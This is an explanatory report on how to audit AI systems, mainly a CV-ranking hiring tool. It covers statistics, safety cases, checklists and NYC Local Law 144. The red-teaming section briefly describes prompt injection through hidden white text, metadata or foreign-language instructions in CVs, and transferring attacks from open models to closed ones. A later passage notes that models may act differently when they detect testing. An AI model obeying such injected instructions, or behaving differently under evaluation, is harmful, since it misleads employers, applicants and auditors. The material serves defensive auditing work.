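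Companies worry that auditors with deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers, or having auditors work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. These arrangements only reduce the risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that someone who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design.

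Researchers also use these labels inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, grey-box access means having the logs, instructions and records of tool use but none of the model's internals. A reader who sees only "grey-box" in an audit report can't tell what access the auditor had.

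The length of an audit also limits what auditors can test. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. With three weeks or less, they write, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. But during a longer audit, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version quite different from the one the auditors tested.

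### Measuring a disparity

Once access is agreed, the auditor needs cases to test. If she picks CVs that she expects to cause trouble, she may find faults quickly, but to estimate how often faults occur, she needs a random sample of real applications, or all of them.

Suppose her random sample contains 200 men, of whom the employer shortlisted 120, and 100 women, of whom it shortlisted 46. The selection rates are 60% and 46%, and 46 divided by 60 is 0.77. That is below the four-fifths benchmark, but another sample would have given a somewhat different ratio. To find out how different, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

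√(1/46 − 1/100 + 1/120 − 1/200) ≈ 0.123.

The natural logarithm of 0.767 is −0.266. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.506 and −0.025, which convert back to a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.60 to 0.98. If the auditor drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

The whole interval is below 1, so she has reasonable evidence that the tool's shortlists favour men. But the interval includes 0.8, so she hasn't shown that the true ratio fails the benchmark. A fair finding would give the estimate of 0.77 with its interval and note that the sample missed the benchmark. More data would narrow the interval slowly. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, it would still run from 0.71 to 0.83, and she would need roughly 9,600 applicants to bring the upper end down to 0.8.

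A passing result deserves the same caution. The tool's March ratio of 0.85 came from 1,800 applicants, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.04. If the claim concerns only the people who applied in March, and the auditor has all their records, the ratio has no sampling error. The interval matters when someone uses the March result to predict how the tool will treat other applicants.

A single ratio can also hide differences between jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for customer service jobs, and the employer shortlists 50 of the men and 60 of the women. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and the employer shortlists 25 of the men and 15 of the women. Overall, the employer shortlists 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, but for engineering jobs alone it is 0.6.

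*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found this problem in real hiring decisions by one vendor's algorithms across many employers. The study counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The study covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that earlier work had averaged results across all the positions a vendor screened for.

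Testing each job separately makes the samples smaller and the confidence intervals wider. An auditor who runs hundreds of tests will also get some false alarms, because at the usual 5% significance level each test has about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging a difference when none exists. She should treat one flagged job as a reason to look further, and more flagged jobs than chance would produce as stronger evidence of a problem.

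### Testing for rare failures

Some failures are too serious to tolerate even at a low rate. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the tool ever mixes up two applicants' files. She submits 300 CVs chosen at random and finds no mix-ups.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor's 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.00994, or about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.) A result of no failures is therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 1%.

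A 1% failure rate would mean 18 mix-ups for an employer with 1,800 applicants and 100,000 for a vendor whose tool handles ten million applications. The 1% is an upper bound. The tool may never fail, but 300 trials can't rule out that rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. About 74% of the time, 300 trials would miss a fault that affects one application in 1,000, and that fault would still cause 10,000 mix-ups in ten million uses.

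Even the 1% bound holds only if the trials are independent and the test CVs resemble the ones that applicants will send. Submitting 300 copies of one CV with different names is closer to running one trial than 300. If the mix-ups happen only when two people with the same name apply on the same day, and the auditor submitted her CVs one at a time, her 300 trials provide almost no evidence of how often mix-ups will happen.

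### Trying to make the system fail

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, testers search for inputs that cause a failure. This works better than random sampling when people may try to cheat the system. An applicant might tailor a CV to get a higher score, for example, so the auditor has to try the changes such a person might make.

For the ranking tool, she might put instructions in white text on a white background, hide them in the file's metadata, or write them in another language. Casper and colleagues recommend combining methods, because people and algorithms tend to find different weaknesses. An auditor with only black-box access can still use white-box methods to develop an attack on an openly available model, then try it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models.

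One successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not how often applicants will exploit it. The success rate in adversarial tests also can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. An unsuccessful search is even harder to interpret. Two days of failed attempts by one person are weak evidence of safety, while three months of failed attempts by a skilled team with white-box access are much better evidence. The auditor therefore needs to report the time, skill and access that went into the search, as well as the result.

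### Logs and interviews

Some criteria concern what people do with the system, such as the rule that recruiters must read the CVs of applicants close to the cut-off before rejecting them. The auditor can't test such criteria by submitting CVs. For this rule, she could draw a random sample of those rejections and check the logs to see whether a recruiter opened each CV, and for how long.

She could check that the logs are complete by comparing the number of applications in the employer's recruitment database with the number of requests in the vendor's records. She could also resubmit some of the logged CVs and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the scores differ, the vendor may have changed the model, or the model may give different answers to the same input. Either would affect how much weight she can give to the earlier results.

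The evidence an auditor can examine depends on who holds the records. An employer that uses another company's model can usually see the logs and instructions but not the weights, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. An outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs unless the companies cooperate.

Interviews help explain what the logs show. A log might show that recruiters kept most CVs open for four seconds. In an interview, the recruiters might explain that they had already read the CVs on paper, or admit that they clicked through because they were behind. Some faults also take expert judgment to understand. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an audit of a radiology system whose researchers wanted a radiologist and a data scientist to sit together and read every case the AI got wrong. But people misremember,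 and they may be reluctant to criticise their employer, so an auditor should check their accounts against records where possible.

### Testing the whole system

An auditor who tests only the model can miss faults elsewhere in the system. Suppose the ranking tool converts each CV to plain text before sending it to the model, and the converter drops the right-hand column of any two-column CV. An applicant whose degree appears in that column would get a low score, even though the model scored the text it received correctly.

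Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 publications on what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with one another and with their surroundings. They open with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the rest of the aircraft, and pilots lacked training to handle the errors it caused. Aerospace auditors work on the principle that system-level tests are needed to find faults at that level.

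The publications looked for faults in three places:

- Between components of one system, as with the CV converter and the model.
- Between a system and the people or organisation using it. In one audit of a child-protection tool, researchers examined whether social workers changed their own risk scores after seeing the algorithm's.
- Between separate AI systems, such as a general-purpose model and a product that another company built on it. The ranking tool is an example.

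The last of these was the hardest to audit. Davis and colleagues found that researchers usually assessed the model and the product separately, and that the companies behind them rarely worked together to trace faults between them. Fewer than 30% of the publications dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems.

The field was also immature in that nearly two-thirds of the publications proposed a method or described a concept without applying an existing method, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, mostly because outsiders couldn't get the data or model details they needed. Most publications (69%) assessed technical performance, more than any other quality, while only about 10% checked whether components were compatible and 7% checked whether anyone had clear authority to oversee the system.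 Davis and colleagues searched the literature in late 2024, so the review includes little of the later work on AI agents. Their figures describe published research, and companies may do system tests that they never publish.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

An auditor can calculate everything correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call a test valid if its results support the conclusion that people draw from them. The four-fifths test compares selection rates. A tool that scored everyone at random would probably pass it, given enough applicants, but would be useless for finding good engineers. To claim that its tool identifies suitable candidates, the vendor would need evidence that the scores predict job performance.

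Auditors often make the mistake of measuring one part of a system and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Davis and colleagues describe a study that claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's accuracy on images. How well a clinic detects melanoma also depends on who takes the picture and what the doctor does with the result.

In a test of dangerous abilities, a model may give a poor answer to a question about making a weapon because it lacks the knowledge or because it is refusing to help. An auditor who mistakes refusal for ignorance will underestimate what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, auditors can tell the two apart more easily if they can read the model's written reasoning or test a version that wasn't trained to refuse. A model may also behave differently because it detects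 that it is being tested.

An auditor can check validity by asking what else could have produced the same result. If women score lower than men on the ranking tool, the model may be penalising them, or the women who applied may have had less experience. The auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. If the scores match, a preference based on names is less likely. The model might still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women, and the auditor would need different pairs to test for that.

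### What readers need to know about the audit

Readers can judge an audit only if the auditor reports how it was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six subjects: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the auditee chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It also proposes that auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

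They scored 20 existing reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 points per subject depending on how fully it covered the subject. Average scores were highest for what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). The average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest.

Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as their access to the model, computing power or time. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. Three mentioned how the company selected or paid people, or what conflicts of interest they had, but mostly for test participants who were compared with the AI rather than for the evaluators. Four stated whether the report had undergone peer review or another quality check before publication.

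These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report could get full marks for outside review by stating that it had none and justifying that. Many of the 20 were technical papers or model descriptions by the developers themselves, not independent audits. The omissions still matter, because a reader who is told that evaluators found no dangerous behaviour can't judge how reassuring that is without knowing whether they had two days or two months to look.

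Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found that only two required or recommended disclosing the auditors' access and resources. Fuller disclosure takes time that small audit teams may not have, and companies will want to keep some details confidential. Auditors could deal with much of this by redacting sensitive passages and saying they have done so.

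None of the 20 reports specified when its findings would no longer apply. For the ranking tool, the auditor could state that her result holds only while the vendor keeps the same model and instructions and the employer shortlists a similar share of applicants. The employer would then know to ask for another test when it cut its shortlist from 336 people to 100.

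## How does evidence-based assurance differ from completing a checklist?

Checklist compliance means showing that each item on a fixed list of documents, policies or controls is present. An auditor who knows how to test a system may not do so, because her instructions call only for documents. Evidence-based assurance means using tested evidence and an explicit argument to show that a specific claim about the system is true. Two auditors using these different approaches can reach opposite conclusions about the same employer in the same month.

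### One requirement, audited twice

Suppose that, to meet the requirement "a human reviews rejected applicants", the employer now promises to review every rejection, not just those close to the cut-off. In March, 1,800 people applied. The ranking tool's top 300 went straight onto the shortlist, and the tool marked the other 1,500 for rejection. Recruiters reinstated 36 of those, bringing the shortlist to 336.

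The first auditor works from a checklist with four items: a written policy on human review, a named person in charge of it, training records for the recruiters, and a screenshot of the button that lets them overrule the tool. The employer sends all four. She ticks them off in an afternoon and passes the employer in a factually correct report.

The second auditor starts by turning the requirement into a claim that could prove false. The review is meant to catch people whom the tool wrongly rejects, so she and the employer agree on the claim that, in March, recruiters read the CV of every applicant marked for rejection and reinstated at least 70% of the qualified ones. Before she sees any data, she writes down what would defeat the claim: more than a few unopened CVs, a reinstatement rate below 70% among qualified applicants, or a rule that recruiters need a manager's permission to reinstate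 anyone.

She then draws a random sample of 300 from the 1,500. The logs show that recruiters opened 282 of those CVs. Someone rejected the other 18 unopened in a single batch, which suggests that about 90 people that month had no review.

Recruiters overruled the tool in 36 of 1,500 cases, or 2.4%. A rate this low could mean that the tool is good or that the recruiters aren't paying attention. To tell which, the auditor needs to know how many of the rejections were wrong. She asks two experienced recruiters from another department to read all 300 CVs in the sample against the job requirements, without seeing the tool's score or the first decision. They agree that 30 of the 300 applicants were qualified. The original recruiters had reinstated seven people in the sample, six of whom are among the 30.

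The review corrected 6 of 30 wrong rejections, or 20%. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%, far below the claimed 70%, so the second auditor fails the employer. Over the whole month, the tool probably marked about 150 qualified people for rejection. Recruiters kept about 30 of them and rejected the other 120.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to use, gives a formula that helps to show where the first auditor went wrong:

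expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of that harm

Here a failure is a wrong rejection by the tool, which happened to 150 of 1,800 applicants, or 8.3%. Human review can lower only the second factor, the probability that a failure harms someone, which was 80% in March. Multiplying the two gives 6.7% of all applicants, the 120 people who wrongly lost their opportunity. An auditor who approves the human review process because a policy exists is in effect treating the 80% as close to zero.

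Srivastava's rule is to credit a safeguard only after someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. For human review, that means showing that reviewers have the information, time, competence, authority and independence to spot a mistake and overrule it. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method as a whole leads to better decisions, but the rule is sensible on its own.

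The 2025 paper *No Thoughts Just AI* suggests that a correction rate as low as 20% is plausible. Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without the AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Recruiters may behave differently because they know the job and answer for the hire, but the result gives an auditor good reason to measure how often reviewers correct the AI before relying on their review.

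The second audit has weaknesses too. The panel can be wrong about who was qualified, and a generous panel would make the original recruiters look worse than they were. The audit is also slow, since two people who each read 300 CVs at five minutes per CV need 50 hours between them. In a quicker test, the auditor submits 20 invented applicants who are plainly qualified, arranges for them to get low scores, and counts how many the recruiters reinstate. These applicants are easier to judge than real ones, though, so the test will tend to make the recruiters look better than they are.

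### The parts of an assurance case

The second auditor's reasoning is still in her head and her spreadsheets. An assurance case puts such reasoning in a structured document that links a claim to its evidence through stated arguments and assumptions. If the claim is about safety, the document is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and aerospace, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted it. The organisation responsible for the system usually writes the case, and an auditor or regulator then looks for flaws in it.

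For the ranking tool, the claim at the top is that recruiters reinstated at least 70% of the qualified applicants whom the tool had marked for rejection in March. The argument explains why the evidence should lead anyone to believe this. Here it runs: a recruiter corrects a mistake by reading the CV, recognising a qualified applicant and overruling the tool, so if recruiters reliably did all of these things, they corrected most mistakes. That gives three smaller claims to support:

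| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters read the CVs | Logs show that they opened 282 of a random 300 | Someone who opens a CV reads it | Half of the 282 stayed open for under ten seconds |
| Recruiters recognise qualified applicants | The panel agreed with six of the seven reinstatements in the sample | The panel's judgment is a fair standard | Recruiters missed 24 of the 30 applicants whom the panel thought qualified |
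| Recruiters are free to overrule the tool | The policy allows it, and managers reversed none of the 36 reinstatements | Recruiters feel no pressure to agree with the tool | Two recruiters said that managers query high reinstatement numbers |

The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for AI in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The employer would make the same mistake by writing "recruiters reinstated 36 people" under "human review works". The number is correct, but a reader couldn't tell why 36 reinstatements are enough to show that the review works.

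Safety engineers call a reason to doubt the case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. The 24 missed applicants are a rebutting defeater for the claim that recruiters recognise qualified people. The ten-second readings are an undercutting defeater for the logs, because the recruiters may have read those CVs quickly, but an open file is now only weak evidence that they did. The employer could deal with the undercutting defeater by collecting better evidence, for instance by having recruiters note a reason for each rejection, but better records would not address the 24 missed applicants.

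*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. The employer therefore can't file the case and record the 24 applicants separately. It could lower the claim to something the evidence supports, such as "recruiters corrected about a fifth of the tool's wrong rejections", though few employers would want to publish that. Or it could hide the tool's score from recruiters, give them fewer CVs a day and measure again.

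*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording such objections. The form includes a description of the objection, its source (such as an expert reviewer or a database of past incidents) and the parts of the case it affects. Listing the affected parts is useful because one objection can undermine several. If the employer's logs turned out to be incomplete, for example, the counts of opened CVs and reinstatements would both be unreliable.

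### What a completed checklist can hide

The first auditor missed the 120 applicants because a document can exist without anyone acting on it. The accounting scholar Michael Power thought this was a general problem with auditing. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he argued that an auditor can't inspect all the work of a large organisation, so she inspects its controls and the records they leave. The organisation then has good reason to produce controls and records that an auditor can inspect. Verma and colleagues quote Power's earlier description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

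He called the result a ritual because it can make people feel comfortable whether or not anybody has learned much about the work. He described two ways audits go wrong. In one, the audit is kept separate from the work. Compliance staff at the employer keep a tidy file for the auditors while the recruiters carry on as before. In the other, people change their work to suit the audit. If auditors count the notes recruiters write about each rejection, recruiters will write longer notes and have less time to read CVs.

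Power drew mainly on British public services, universities, hospitals and companies, and his book interprets what happened there without measuring how often audits fail. His argument also applies beyond checklists, because an employer could learn to produce impressive samples and blind panels for its auditors, though a blind panel would be harder to fake than a policy.

A checklist also directs the auditor's attention to what its writers thought of. Suppose the faulty converter that loses part of two-column CVs also supplies the text on the recruiters' screen. A conscientious recruiter will then reject the same applicants as the model, because both are reading the same incomplete text. None of the first auditor's four items would lead her to check that screen. A blind panel reading the original files would probably notice the problem.

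People who know what is on the list may also try to satisfy the items rather than the purpose behind them. Suppose the first auditor's client decides that a policy isn't enough and adds a fifth item requiring recruiters to overrule the tool at least 2% of the time. The employer could meet this requirement by reinstating 30 of the 1,500 applicants, chosen at random.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that current approaches to AI auditing can be "actively harmful". Companies that audit themselves easily slide into safety-washing, or looking safe without being safe. Standards written by the industry lack credibility and get in the way of better ones. Regulation tends to become a fixed set of requirements while the technology keeps changing. Within a year, for example, ChatGPT changed its underlying model and then gained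 the ability to handle images. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this, because people had assumed that a model that only produced text couldn't do it. An auditor using a checklist based on that assumption would have found no problem.

They propose a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date, and auditors who examine a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished models. Aviation and nuclear power have similar bodies. Auditing the process also has a weakness, because a company can have a well-managed process for meeting a poor target, as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates illustrate.

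An outdated audit would be worse than none if somebody dropped a precaution because of it, for instance if the employer stopped spot-checking rejections after the first auditor passed the system. The AutoGPT example shows a standard becoming outdated, but it doesn't show people becoming less careful because they trusted it. Evidence of that comes from an older industry, where the document people trusted was a safety case.

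### What checklists are good for

Checklists are still useful. The first audit took an afternoon, while the second took more than a week of people's time. An employer choosing among 40 vendors can't run a blind panel for each, but it can send them all the same checklist and compare the answers. A failed checklist is often more informative than a passed one. If a vendor can't name anyone responsible for reviewing rejections, the employer knows there is a problem without examining a sample of 300.

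Checklists also help people remember things and insist on them. In a 2020 study, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 people who build AI products. Fairness work tended to be ad hoc and to depend on individuals who cared about it. A checklist could make this work a normal part of the process and give those individuals some backing when they raised a concern. Madaio and colleagues also warned that teams may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit how they work. The study shows what practitioners wanted from a checklist, but it didn't test whether products built with one treat people more fairly.

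Surgery has better evidence on outcomes. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published results from eight hospitals around the world that had adopted a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. At three points in an operation, the team stops to confirm things like the patient's identity, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and whether all the sponges are accounted for. The death rate fell from 1.5% before the checklist to 0.8% after it, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

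Then Ontario pressed its hospitals to use surgical checklists and made them report publicly how often they did. In a 2014 study, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The policy may therefore have had a modest benefit, but the data all but rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the first study.

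Several things could explain the gap. The first study compared the same hospitals before and after, with no control group, so other improvements may have contributed. Ontario's death rate was already low. Teams in Ontario may also have completed the form more faithfully than the checks. Hospitals there reported very high compliance, but such figures can be unreliable. In a 2012 study by Shauna Levy and colleagues at a children's hospital elsewhere, official records showed 100% completion of the checks before the first incision, but observers of 142 operations found that teams performed an average of four of the 13 checks and that no team performed them all.

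Two Norwegian hospitals later introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist to departments in random order, which makes for a fairer comparison. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So the checklist probably works when teams carry it out, but requiring them to report using it probably isn't enough to make them carry it out.

A surgical team, however, uses its checklist during the operation, and most items are things to do or confirm at that moment, whereas the first auditor uses hers weeks later to see whether documents exist. The evidence for surgical checklists is therefore better support for a prompt on the recruiter's screen ("Have you read the whole CV?") than for an auditor's tick beside "review policy".

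### A safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

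In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled finding that the RAF had outsourced the Nimrod's whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer. None of the crew or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it, and very few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly dealt with. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a part of the aircraft where fuel and very hot pipes lay close together.

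According to the review, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a "tickbox" exercise, in the words of the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. An auditor who checked only whether a safety case existed could still have marked that item complete. Haddon-Cave thought such documents had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security, which is close to the harm that Manheim and colleagues fear from AI audits.

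He also complained that auditors of safety cases looked at the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint several years earlier to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He thought they should be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. For the ranking tool, this would mean asking the recruiters, who could have told the employer about the batch of unopened CVs before any auditor found it. Insiders also have reasons to keep quiet, so somebody independent still has to challenge what they write.

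Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind their writers to manage risk and not assume safety. His December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the Ministry of Defence's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry, among others, reviewed the risk case method and rejected it.

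### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

A new name probably wouldn't have done much to change the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who set out to build a case for a system tend to notice evidence that supports it and explain away evidence that doesn't. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) links this confirmation bias to severe accidents.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby say that competent outside reviewers are a good defence but are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. By then a company has usually planned its launch. Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for defeaters to be systematic, and documented as part of the case from the start. They also suggest writing a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. At the employer, a second team would try to show that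 human review doesn't work. The first team would have every reason not to look for the 24 qualified applicants whom the recruiters missed, but the second would want them as evidence.

These remedies can also turn into paperwork. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that some organisations do a single round of objections while others keep returning to the riskiest areas. Without a systematic method, the results depend on the reviewers and their existing beliefs, and the search can become superficial. A team under pressure could record 20 weak objections, refute them all and leave out the one that matters. Researchers disagree about how much refuting an objection should raise a reader's confidence. It seems safer to ask whether any objection changed the claim or delayed a launch than to count how many the team resolved.

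The surgical checklist is at least supported by trials. People who recommend safety cases for AI tend to point instead to the dangerous industries that use them, and Feakins and colleagues note that two founding papers on the subject do this. But aviation and nuclear power have many other protections, including experienced regulators and decades of accident reports, so it is hard to say how much of their safety record is due to safety cases.

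### Safety cases at the AI developers

Frontier developers began to adopt safety cases around 2024. Feakins and colleagues approve of the idea but think much of this work uses the name without the method. In their field, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it current until the system is retired. Writers on AI have mostly treated it as an argument that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe.

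The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt opposes using safety cases for frontier AI because he thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair answer about safety cases done well, but Greenblatt worries more about what happens when a company needs a particular conclusion by a particular date, and the Nimrod case gives him some support.

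In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes that contain it during research, tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. A safety case would have to show that these protections work.

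Asking for the argument during training partly addresses the complaint that AI developers write safety cases too late. But OpenAI's own staff still build the systems these documents cover, much as the employer's staff wrote its policy on human review. An outside auditor could test a safety case from OpenAI the way the second auditor tested the employer's claim, by choosing a safeguard that the argument relies on, setting up the kind of failure it should stop, and counting how often the safeguard works.

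## What have legally required audits found so far?

Two laws have already made companies hire outside auditors and publish the results. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. Both laws have disappointed many of the people who study them, for reasons that call for different remedies. A regulator can punish companies that skip an audit, but that doesn't fix an audit that measures too little, and even a thorough audit won't help unless someone acts on the results.

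### What New York's bias audit measures

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor examine its tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then uses them to calculate "impact ratios", which compare each group's rate with that of the most successful group. The ranking tool's 0.85 in March was one such ratio. The city's rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race, such as Hispanic women.

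If a tool gives scores, each group's rate is the share of its members who score above the median. This rate can hide a large gap in who gets shortlisted. Suppose that 510 of the 1,000 men who applied to the employer scored above the median, and 390 of the 800 women. The rates are 51% and 48.75%, so the ratio is 0.96. The employer could comply by publishing that ratio, even though it never interviews half its applicants and, in September, women reached its 100-person shortlist at 0.64 times the men's rate.

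Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, creates no legal duty to act on a disparity. Under that law, an employer with a ratio of 0.5 could post it and change nothing. A rejected applicant might then sue under ordinary discrimination law and use the published audit as evidence, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing one.

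The required calculations leave out age and disability, and they don't test whether the scores predict who will do the job well. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process, and they leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with the reliability of the data the law requires and with the groups that data covers. They work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm with an interest in more demanding audits, but the gaps are visible in the rules themselves.

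So even if every employer complied, applicants would learn fairly little.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment.

The employer in the running example could say that its recruiters give the score the same weight as work experience and the cover letter. It would then not have to get an audit or notify candidates. It could also cite its policy that a human reviews every rejection, even though the recruiters overruled only 2.4% of the tool's rejections in March. An outsider would need the logs to see that the tool was making nearly all the decisions, and the employer doesn't have to file its reasoning with the city.

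For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Lara Groves and colleagues separately counted 19 published audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

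These figures don't establish that employers are widely breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may be breaking it, but it may also not use such a tool, or may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the rules don't cover it. In each case, the student investigators saw only a website with no audit, so they couldn't tell whether the employer had complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

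The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of those that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools in New York may pass the four-fifths test, or employers with poor results may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them and published nothing. For example, if 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and 38 of those 40 don't publish, the public sees 62 audits, of which 60 look good. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, so the published results reveal little about hiring tools in general.

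### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

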